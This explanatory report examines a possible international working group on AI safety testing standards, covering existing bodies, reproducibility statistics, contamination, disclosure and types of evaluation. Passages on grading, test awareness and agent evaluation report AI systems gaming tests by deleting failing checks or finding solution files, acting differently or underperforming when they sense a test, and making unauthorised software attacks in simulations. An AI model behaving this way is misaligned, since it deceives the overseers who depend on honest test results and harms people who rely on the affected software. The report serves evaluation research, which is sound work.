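# An international working group on AI safety testing standards: what it would cover, who would take part, and what comparable bodies have achieved

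## What is an international working group on AI safety testing standards?

An international working group on AI safety testing standards would bring together experts from several countries to agree on how to test whether an advanced AI system is safe, and would publish the agreement so that any laboratory could follow it. No body with this name exists, and no existing body does all of this work, though several do parts of it. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union write guidance for testers, committees in formal standards organisations draft specifications, AI companies compare methods among themselves, and the United Nations convenes scientists and diplomats. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, called the result "a cacophony rather than solutions".

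### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model several hundred graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers, and count how many it answers correctly. The evaluation is automated if software marks the answers, and that software is often another language model.

A standard is a published, agreed specification that anyone can apply. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital communications, has published one for assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a tester using the standard identifies the assessment's requirements, prepares a test environment and datasets, runs the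 tests, analyses the results and may publish them.

Best practice guidance is advice that experts or institutes have agreed on but that lacks the formal status of a standard. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises evaluators, but does not require them, to compare automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which links the government institutes.

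Regulation, by contrast, is legally binding. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, as NAAIMES notes, model evaluations must be internally valid, apply to real conditions and be reproducible.

Three more terms concern trust in the tester. Conformity assessment means checking and attesting that a product, process or laboratory meets a standard. For example, an inspector compares the records of a chatbot test with the steps of the published method and signs a certificate if they match. Accreditation is a judgement on the laboratory's competence. For instance, a national accreditation body may inspect a laboratory's staff, instruments and record-keeping before its measurements of lead in drinking water count officially. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which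 one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. ITU (2025), in *AI Standards for Global Impact*, describes the aim, which is that a test run in Nairobi should carry the same weight in New York. There is little reason to rely on a Nairobi result in New York unless both laboratories used the same method and somebody competent has checked that they did.

### Four forms a working group can take

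The best-known form is a group inside a formal standards organisation. In ISO and IEC, the two large international ones, national standards bodies nominate experts to draft a standard by consensus, then vote on the text. One proposal now in this process, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would standardise benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) for generative AI. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, took it up at its plenary in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Other organisations, such as the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, admit companies directly as members. ETSI already has a working group on AI testing, whose tasks include certification and continuous conformity assessment.

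ITU's permanent study groups can also set up a looser kind of group, called a focus group, which ITU describes as quick to create, usually short-lived, and free to choose its own leadership, financing and working methods. The focus group on trust and identity for AI agents, which dates from June 2026, is open to engineers, lawyers, policy specialists and regulators. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group*, it has two co-chairs and reports to the study group on security. A focus group's text becomes a standard only if the parent body takes it through formal approval. This is slower, but lawmakers and buyers can then cite the standard by number and so make it compulsory.

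The Network, formed in November 2024, consists of government institutes, and each government decides which institute represents it. In December 2025 it took its present name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members work by consensus. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the outcome of their December 2025 meeting in San Diego as a "preliminary consensus", and added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would continue to advocate for American interests in the discussions. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects the Network's first guidance document to make evaluations easier to compare, but nobody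 is obliged to use it. UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, but, as CEPA points out, it cannot impose a decision on any company or government.

An expert group serving treaty talks gets its members from governments and reports to diplomats. The classic example is the group of seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Such a group usually works by consensus, and its findings bind only states that ratify a treaty containing them. AI has only a loosely similar arrangement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members the UN General Assembly appoints, presented its first report to governments in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as IISD reported. Governments use the Dialogue for discussion, not to negotiate a treaty. At a panel in Geneva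 the same month, ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, said binding global frameworks were out of reach in the present political climate, according to Tech Policy Press.

Companies can also form a body of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum's published plan was for the founders to settle its charter, governance and funding and to lead it through a working group and an executive board, while an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds would help guide strategy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a second such body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A company-led group can include the people who know the models best, but its rules hold only as long as members choose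 to follow them or somebody outside enforces them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

### Why people want common standards, and why some would wait

The most practical argument for a working group is that it could reduce duplicated work. Several jurisdictions and firms are building their own pre-release tests for models. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists a voluntary American framework that gives the government up to 30 days of access before release, a requirement at China's Shanghai AI Lab to test for extreme risks, a framework from the Emirati company G42 that tightens scrutiny as capabilities grow, and the duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer active in all these places might have to run several different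 tests for much the same danger.

Common testing methods would help even if countries' laws stayed different. If one country required a test that another only recommended, the developer would run it once for both. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes this argument and adds that lower costs would make it easier for new firms to enter the market. It does not estimate the saving, so the argument is plausible but unproven for now.

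There is firmer evidence that results from different testers are hard to compare. The UK and Singapore institutes led a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Singapore covered data leaks and fraud, and the UK covered cybersecurity. The participants chose to study the test methods rather than rank the models because earlier exercises had shown, in the words of UK AISI, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Differences in terminology are also a problem. ISO, NIST, ITU, the engineering association IEEE and the OECD all have vocabularies for risk and evidence, and ITU found that these overlap only in part, which makes translating between them slow and error-prone.

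Weak tests can also be used to reassure buyers. ITU gives the example of an imaginary car dealer who, when asked how fast a car is, replies that it is probably the fastest and that all the customers are happy. Asked about safety, the dealer offers certificates but no numbers. A company buying a chatbot to handle insurance claims is in much the same position, since few agreed measures of quality exist and most of what the seller can show is marketing. A shared standard would give the buyer numbers, but they might not mean much, because a certificate for meeting an undemanding standard reassures people just as well as one for meeting a strict standard. Certificates can also go out of date. ITU observes that developers now update models weekly, so an annual certificate describes a product that has since changed.

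The main worry about common standards is that they would lock in methods before the science is ready. UK AISI acknowledged that evaluation science had not yet settled on best practice for whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The Network's guidance is narrow for a related reason. NAAIMES covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, which together cover much of what people mean by "safety".

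Premature standards could do harm by keeping flawed tests in use. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. If its questions leak into training data, scores rise without any gain in ability. NAAIMES also warns that automated marking draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A laboratory can drop a test that develops one of these problems, but if a law cites the test by name, developers have to keep passing it until someone amends the standard or the law.

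Some institutions therefore prefer a common procedure to a common test. ANSI (2026) reported that NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations build their own evaluations in four stages instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The roadmap on the OECD site likewise recommends balancing standardisation with customisation, so that evaluations can suit different languages, cultures and uses.

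The worry applies less to some parts of a test than to others. NAAIMES holds that scoring criteria should always be the same across models, while prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do. Shared definitions and reporting rules also remain useful when the benchmark changes. A working group could reasonably agree on these now and revise the test questions often. NIST was similarly cautious with AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks, which it presented as preliminary and opened to public comment until March 2026.

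### The 2025 ITU workshop

ITU brought many of these concerns together on 9 July 2025 in an "Open Dialogue on Trustworthy AI Testing" at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The takeaways from an earlier preparatory session included the suggestion that ITU "could play a leading role" in international collaboration on testing. This suggestion appears in ITU's own account, and the agency has an obvious interest in it.

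According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the participants divided into three groups. The capacity-building group complained of confusing terminology, tests that differ from real use, and limited and unequal access to models. It also found that the ability to test varies dramatically between regions, with emerging economies particularly affected. It asked for standard terms and metrics and a clear division of roles.

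The group on standards, best practices and conformity assessment wanted to work on test environments, data requirements and reproducibility, and on risks including misuse, cyberattacks and biological threats. It proposed technical reports mapping existing standards, and discussions to prepare for new ones, possibly in an ITU focus group. It also asked for a regular dialogue on security testing of frontier models. The group on institutional frameworks found information sharing inadequate. It proposed a coordination framework with feedback loops, in which international organisations would take complementary roles and avoid repeating each other's work. ITU reports that the participants agreed to keep talking and named technical reports as a valuable next step. They did not set up a standing group, and the published outcomes contain no budget or deadline.

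After the workshop, in December 2025, ITU registered a technical report on security evaluation methods for AI agents, due in December 2027. China Telecom, China Mobile, the phone maker Vivo and CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, support the work. The topic fits what the workshop asked for, although the entry in ITU's work programme does not mention it. That same month, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement in Seoul praising standards "reinforced through conformity assessment". The statement's four commitments, set out in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), concern the social side of standards, human rights, an inclusive community and capacity building, and do not create a group on testing.

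ITU returned to the subject on 10 July 2026 with a workshop on AI benchmarking and AI-powered testing. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), an account from a regional communications body that took part, suggests that the programme dealt with declining model performance and the use of AI to write and run software tests. These topics differ from the security testing of frontier models that participants had asked for a year earlier. The focus group had not appeared by November 2026 either, when ITU listed AI focus groups on energy, cities, telecommunication networks, embodied AI and the identity of agents, but none on safety testing.

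## What must be agreed before two laboratories can get the same result?

Whichever body took on the work would have to describe each test in enough detail for a second laboratory to repeat it and get much the same result. For automated tests, it could start from the Network's guidance of July 2026 and NIST AI 800-2, the American draft that guidance builds on. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and outlined it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December, as its list of recent publications shows none, though that list may be incomplete. The draft covers both running tests and analysing the results, while the Network's guidance mostly stops once the test has run.

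Suppose a government asks two laboratories, one in Lisbon and one in Osaka, to test independently how well a new model answers graduate-level chemistry questions.

### From the question to the benchmark

Both teams first need to know the purpose of the test and its construct, which is the ability or tendency the test is meant to measure. The Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately. If the government asks only for a test of "chemistry", the Lisbon team might test knowledge of reaction mechanisms while the Osaka team tests the ability to plan a synthesis, and they could report different numbers even if neither made a mistake.

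A standard can supply common definitions and require evaluators to write down a test's purpose before running it. The Network also considers it good practice to preregister tests, which means drafting the experiments and the report, and getting both approved, before setting up the model. Someone must still judge whether the construct suits the decision. A ministry choosing an AI tutor for universities and a ministry worried about chemical weapons need different tests, and only people who know university teaching or the weapons threat can specify them.

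The teams must then consider construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to. A model that reliably picks the right answer out of four may still be unable to help a student whose experiment has failed, because the student cannot give it four answers to choose from. Under the guidance, evaluators should explain why they chose these tasks and this metric, compare the test with others on the same subject, and state whether they expect the score to predict a real-world outcome. A standard can require this explanation so that critics can challenge it, but the explanation may still be wrong.

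Most evaluators will use an existing benchmark. The Network advises them to read some of the questions where they can, and to record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or is only related to it. The questions should be varied, numerous enough, and neither too easy nor too hard. A baseline, such as the score of human experts, helps show whether a result of 10% is poor or impressive. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to the American draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well on subjective or changing ones.

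Evaluators cannot rely on the difficulty labels that come with a benchmark. For NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods, NIST analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The difficulty that GPQA-Diamond's question-writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty NIST estimated from the models' answers (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026). Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models.

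A standard could name one version of one benchmark, which would make the Lisbon and Osaka results easy to compare until the questions leaked or every model scored near the top. It could instead list conditions that a benchmark must meet. These would stay valid for longer but would let the two teams choose different benchmarks. A working group might do best to keep a short list of approved benchmarks and revise it every few months.

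### The protocol

The protocol is the full set of operating instructions: which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. Two careful teams can easily end up with different protocols, because there are many settings and some look too minor to mention. The Network asks evaluators to record the settings in the table below, but does not prescribe values for them. The last two columns suggest how a standard could go further and what its limits would be.

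| Setting | How it affects the score | What a standard could fix | What the evaluator must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness (temperature and similar parameters) | Answers vary between runs, and some variation remains even at temperature zero | The value, or a duty to report it | Whether real users would choose that value |
| Reasoning effort | More effort generally raises both scores and costs | A level for each type of test | How much effort a determined user would pay for |
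| Provider | Companies that serve the same model may offer shorter context lengths or store its parameters less precisely | A duty to name the provider and any known serving details | Whether a difference is large enough to justify a new run |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | Whether they stay on | Which choice fits the risk in question |
| Attempts per question | Some scoring rules count one success in several tries as a pass | The number of attempts and the counting rule | Whether several tries are realistic |

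Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and report very different scores if they count correct answers differently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt, and it tries every question five times. If the evaluators average the attempts, the model scores 30%. If they count a question as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, a rule called pass@5, it scores about 83%. If they require a majority of the five attempts to be correct, it scores about 16%. All three figures are accurate, and the choice between them depends on the use. An attacker who can check each attempt needs only one success, while a patient asking about a drug dose gets one answer and may be unable to check it.

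The protocol should also resemble real use as far as is practical. Customers of a shop's chatbot, for example, write short, misspelt messages and add details later. Testing with messages like these gives a more relevant result than testing with tidy examination questions, but the protocol is harder to standardise, so another laboratory will find the result harder to repeat.

### The same prompt or the best prompt?

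Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. In this part of the protocol, the aim of testing every model the same way conflicts most with the aim of finding what each one can do. Suppose the Lisbon and Osaka teams have to compare model A with model B. The Lisbon team writes one prompt, which happens to suit model A, and uses it for both. Model A scores 65% and model B scores 55%. The Osaka team spends a week looking for the best prompt for each model and gets 66% for model A and 65% for model B.

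Lisbon's scores are comparable in the sense that only the model changed, but they understate what model B can do. Osaka's scores come closer to what each model can do, but they also depend on the skill and effort the staff put into each one. Model B might have had the higher score if somebody in Osaka had known its quirks better.

The Network wants the marking to stay the same for all models and lets the prompts vary with the purpose of the test. This seems right, because whether it is worse to overstate or understate a model's ability depends on the decision being made. A company that will put one fixed prompt into its product learns most from a test with that prompt. A government that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should worry more about understating it, since a criminal whose first prompt fails will try others.

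A standard can regulate how evaluators search for the best prompt, though it cannot specify that prompt for a model that does not exist yet. It could give each model the same budget, for example 50 prompts or 40 hours of staff time, and require evaluators to publish both the score from a common prompt and the best score they found. The guidance sets no such budget, but it does ask evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded, so that others can assess whether the test was fair.

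Tuning can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be almost 4 points too high, because the evaluator has picked the luckiest of the 20. The Network therefore wants evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave only 40 to 60 for the reported result, making it much less precise than one based on all 200.

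### Grading and debugging

Software can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Longer answers usually need another language model as a judge, using a rubric that describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Chemists would still have to decide what a good answer looks like, but a standard could fix the rubric, the judge and its version, and the number of answers that people must also mark as a check. It could also set a minimum level of agreement between the human and automatic marks.

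Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model whose true score is 60% then gets 61%, but one whose true score is 30% gets 35.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 25.5. Evaluators can reduce such errors by using several judges, or by using a small set of human marks to correct the automatic ones.

Mistakes in the answer key are harder to notice. Researchers at Princeton University describe a case in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), their response to the American draft. They were studying how well AI agents predict their own success, partly with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Whenever the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent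 scored better at predicting its own success.

Debugging begins with small trial runs and continues throughout the test. The most troublesome faults inflate the score. A model may search for the answers online, delete the checks that its program fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Other faults lower the score, such as a badly configured server or a formatting error that prevents the marking software from reading correct answers. The Network recommends that evaluators read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and use software to scan the rest.

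A standard could cover much of this. It could require evaluators to isolate the test environment, switch off internet access unless the task needs it, keep complete logs, and record the versions of the model and the test code. Deciding what counts as cheating takes more thought. Looking up a boiling point online is cheating in a test of knowledge, but it may be acceptable in a test of research skills, since a good chemist would do the same.

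The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with scores from the developer or other published tests, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty server, but a team that looks for faults only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to correct its results towards the developer's figure. A standard could prevent this by requiring the same checks when the scores agree.

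### How much of a difference is chance?

Even if the teams in Lisbon and Osaka agreed on everything so far, their scores would differ somewhat by chance. Suppose a model gets 60% on 200 independent questions, meaning that a right answer to one doesn't make a right answer to another more likely. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 53% to 67%.

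Small differences between models therefore require large tests. Suppose one model's true score is 60% and another's is 65%, and each answers its own independent set of questions. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are in fact equal. The number of questions per model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

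The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because hard questions then lower both scores and their effect partly cancels out. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, about 620 shared questions are enough to detect a five-point difference. A standard could therefore require evaluators to use shared questions when they compare models, and to calculate in advance how many they need. How small a difference the test should detect depends on the decision. Five points may not matter to somebody choosing a homework helper, but could matter a great deal if the questions concern the handling of toxins.

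All these calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. NIST AI 800-3 calls performance on that population generalized accuracy, and performance on the particular questions in the benchmark benchmark accuracy. The two need different error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy on these 200 questions, the only chance variation comes from the model giving different answers on different runs.

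If two-thirds of the variance in the example comes from differences between questions and one-third from inconsistent answers to the same question, the standard error with one run is 3.5 points for generalized accuracy and 2 for benchmark accuracy. With five runs, these fall to about 3 and 0.9. Repeating the test therefore makes the estimate of how the model does on these questions much more precise, but helps much less in estimating how it would do on others. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. If the Lisbon team reports one of these measures and the Osaka team the other, they could appear to disagree even though they have the same data.

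NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together. It often gave narrower error bars but required more assumptions. It also separated kinds of inconsistency that an average doesn't show. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their results varied less across attempts at the same question but more from one question to another.

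The Princeton researchers argue that this consistency should have its own score. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that an agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails an unpredictable 30%, because its owner can avoid using it for those tasks. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The findings are still a good reason to require several runs, which the American draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

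### How much comes from the laboratories?

A laboratory can get consistent results each time it repeats a test and still disagree with other laboratories. Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability, the agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement when different laboratories carry out the test.

Suppose a third team, in Nairobi, joins the exercise. Each team runs the chemistry test four times and averages the results. Lisbon gets 52, Osaka 60 and Nairobi 65. Within each laboratory, single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reproducibility variance is the sum of two parts:

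s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation between runs in one laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories. The run-to-run variance is s_r² = 3² = 9. The three laboratory averages have a variance of 43, which includes some run-to-run noise. Each average covers four runs, so this noise contributes 9/4 = 2.25, leaving s_L² = 43 − 2.25 = 40.75. Adding the two variances gives s_R² = 49.75, so the reproducibility standard deviation s_R is about 7 points.

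More than four-fifths of that variance comes from the laboratories. If they did not differ, their averages would typically vary by only 1.5 points. Two single runs in the same laboratory would differ by more than about 8 points only one time in 20. For single runs in different laboratories, that limit rises to almost 20 points. A government that set its safety threshold at 58% would get a different verdict from Lisbon than from Osaka or Nairobi, and it could not detect this disagreement from the confidence interval around any one team's average.

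More runs would hardly help. If each team ran the test 100 times, the standard deviation of their averages would fall only from about 6.6 to 6.4 points. If the disagreement comes from the prompt, the judge or the provider, more questions would not remove it either. They would narrow each team's error bars around the wrong number, making the teams more certain of their results.

The teams would instead have to find out what they did differently. Lisbon could adopt Osaka's prompt, then its judge, then its provider, and see when the score changes. That would show a working group which instruction to tighten first. But three laboratories are too few to estimate the spread well. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the averages runs from about 3 to 41 points, so a working group would need considerably more laboratories before publishing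 a dependable figure for its method.

### Leaked questions and models that notice the test

Laboratories can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because the same fault can affect all their results. The most familiar such fault is contamination, in which test questions leak into training data. Suppose 20 of the 200 chemistry questions have leaked and the model answers all 20 correctly. If it would otherwise have scored 60%, it will score about 64%. Lisbon and Osaka will both get the inflated score, and their agreement will make it look correct.

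Keeping some questions secret offers partial protection. Evaluators can compare a model's scores on the public and secret questions, and a large gap suggests contamination. But the comparison needs many secret questions. With 800 public questions, 200 secret ones and a model that scores about 60%, the gap must be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant. If a tenth of the public questions had leaked, the expected gap would be 4 points, and evaluators would usually miss it. An even split of 500 and 500 would lower the threshold only to about 6 points.

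Keeping all the questions secret is safer but more restrictive. In summer 2026 NIST launched AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes plans for four phases, beginning with a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, since the programme starts with few datasets. Testing can also expose the questions, because a laboratory that tests a model on the developer's servers sends them there. A standard would therefore need to cover how long the developer may keep the questions and whether it may train on them.

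Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which could be an exam-style question, an implausibly neat scenario or an obviously fictional company name. This matters most in tests of behaviour, because a model that refuses to help with fraud only when the request looks like a test would pass and still be dangerous. It can also affect tests of ability, if a model does worse on purpose.

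Evaluators can search transcripts for places where a model says it is probably being tested. The Network asks them to report such remarks with the results and discuss the possible effect. If a scan finds them in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, that 5% is not an estimate of how often the model recognised the test, because a model can respond to clues without mentioning them. The Network regards measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem, and its guidance gives no estimate of how common either contamination or test awareness is.

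A standard can specify a method for scanning transcripts and a format for reporting the findings. It can also require prompts that resemble real use, but evaluators will have to judge whether they are close enough. Keeping the questions secret does not solve this problem, because a question no model has seen before can still look like a test. The clues that a prompt is a test may also differ between laboratories. If Lisbon writes formal prompts and Osaka copies the style of real customers, a model may behave differently in each place, and the difference will show up in s_L.

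### What to publish and what to withhold

Another team can find the cause of a disagreement only if the report contains enough detail. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness by default, with exceptions, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the uses to which the result applies
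- the method, including the metric, the data and any instructions to human or automatic judges
- the version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any relationship with the developer or another conflict of interest.

The institute proposes that almost every evaluation should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model answers 87 correctly, the difference could easily be due to chance. The American draft also calls for measures of uncertainty, and for claims limited to what the benchmark covers.

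The institute would withhold three kinds of material: datasets that contain dangerous information, such as detailed answers about making weapons; records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which criminals could use as instructions; and test questions. Published questions can contaminate training data, and a developer could also use them to generate similar ones for training. The institute therefore believes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions can substantially reduce contamination, although evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

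When evaluators withhold data, they can explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps publish invented examples of the same type. How much they disclose would depend on the audience. The public would get enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive sensitive material under controls, and developers might need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them.

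This arrangement conflicts somewhat with publishing transcripts, which the Princeton researchers strongly support. They read complete records of agents working on τ-bench and found that the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed. But a transcript normally contains the question and often a good answer, so once it is published, the question can no longer be used for testing. Evaluators could publish transcripts for the questions they are about to retire and keep the others private.

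Developers have the best reason to see a model's failures in detail, but they are also the ones who could train the next model on the test. A reasonable rule would give them descriptions and examples of the failures, but not the remaining secret questions.

The public cannot repeat a test whose questions are secret, but the Osaka laboratory can repeat Lisbon's test if Lisbon sends it the questions under agreed controls. Replication would therefore depend on trusted laboratories sharing questions with each other. ISED suggests that impartial third parties, including the Network's own institutes, could hold the secret data. These holders would need a common rule on who may receive the questions, because sharing them with more laboratories makes the result easier to check but also increases the risk of a leak.

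## Which risks, systems and stages of development should the standards cover?

Rules on prompts, marking and error bars suit automated benchmarks best. A benchmark can show that a model answers chemistry questions well, but a government may want to know whether the model would help a novice make a weapon, or whether it would follow its instructions when working alone. The Network's July 2026 guidance doesn't cover tests that address such questions, although its later publications may.

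### Six kinds of test beyond the automated benchmark

Red teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. One success proves that a weakness exists, but finding nothing proves much less because a more skilled or patient team might have succeeded. A standard can set the hours of testing, the access to the model and the definition of a success. It cannot usefully prescribe a list of attacks, since developers would block those and could leave others open. Two laboratories that follow the same standard may therefore find different weaknesses without either making a mistake.

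An agent evaluation tests a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The result depends partly on how long the agent may keep trying and on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and tracks its progress. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A standard could call for scores at several caps, to show whether more computing power would still raise them. Another difficulty is cheating, which the institute found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even so, agent tests are probably the easiest of the six kinds to add, because NAAIMES considers many of its existing practices suitable for them. Agents are also the Network's next priority, according to UK AISI.

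In an expert capability assessment, specialists judge whether a system can do their kind of work at a professional level. A toxicologist might read a model's plan for an experiment and decide whether it would work. This catches errors that a multiple-choice test misses, but specialists are expensive and often disagree. A standard could require two of them to mark each answer independently, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and to publish how often they agreed.

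Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. An evaluator might set a task that the model can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. The count depends heavily on the situations the evaluator invents, and nobody knows how often similar ones arise in real use, so a rate of 3% means little on its own. Comparisons between models are more useful. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that other people depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Another laboratory could check whether its own scenarios rank the models in the same order.

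A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it, for example when they can only search the internet. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. When the concern is a weapon, they can use a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 20% of volunteers succeed with an internet search alone and 30% succeed when they also have the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers need about 290 people in each group. Finding nearly 600 volunteers with the right background can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Laboratories in different countries would also recruit from different populations, so a standard would have to specify the volunteers' training as carefully as the task.

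Open-world evaluations are the newest kind. An agent gets a long, loosely defined job in the real world, such as publishing a working phone app, and researchers study a few attempts closely instead of averaging hundreds. This can reveal abilities and failures that no test designer thought of. But conditions change between attempts (the app store may change its review rules, for example), so a second laboratory cannot repeat the test exactly. A standard could still specify what records to keep, when people may step in to help, and how to prevent harm.

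NAAIMES recommends a "layered" approach that combines several kinds of test. A working group would need a different goal for each layer. It could reasonably expect two laboratories to get nearly the same score on a benchmark. For red teaming and open-world tests, it could ask only that both follow the same procedure and report fully what they did.

### Which risks?

Developers roughly agree on the most serious dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tests for three of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour.

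Cyberattacks are the most promising area to start with, because software can often check whether an agent has reached a protected file, and institutes in different countries have worked together on such tests. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Testing for biological and chemical weapons risks is harder to standardize, because the test questions and good answers are dangerous. A working group could agree on how to design a study and on harmless substitute tasks, and leave the sensitive material to national laboratories. It should also consider software other than chatbots. In October, UK AISI tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

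Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides the relevant abilities into AI research, skills that come before dangerous ones, and self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers. Tests of these abilities show what a system could do if it acted against its operators. Propensity tests, which examine whether it would do so, are much less settled, so a group might at first have to limit itself to shared definitions and a common format for describing scenarios.

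Tests for all the other risks should cover multiple languages, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in Swahili. A model used to grade answers might also misjudge a fluent answer in Thai. The joint exercise on agents led by the Singapore and UK institutes tested for fraud and data leaks in nine languages. Testing across languages is perhaps the clearest case for an international group, since few countries have enough native-speaking experts to check more than a handful of languages. Test scenarios also need to be adapted to each country rather than translated literally, because a fraud scenario built around an American cheque would make little sense where everyone pays by phone.

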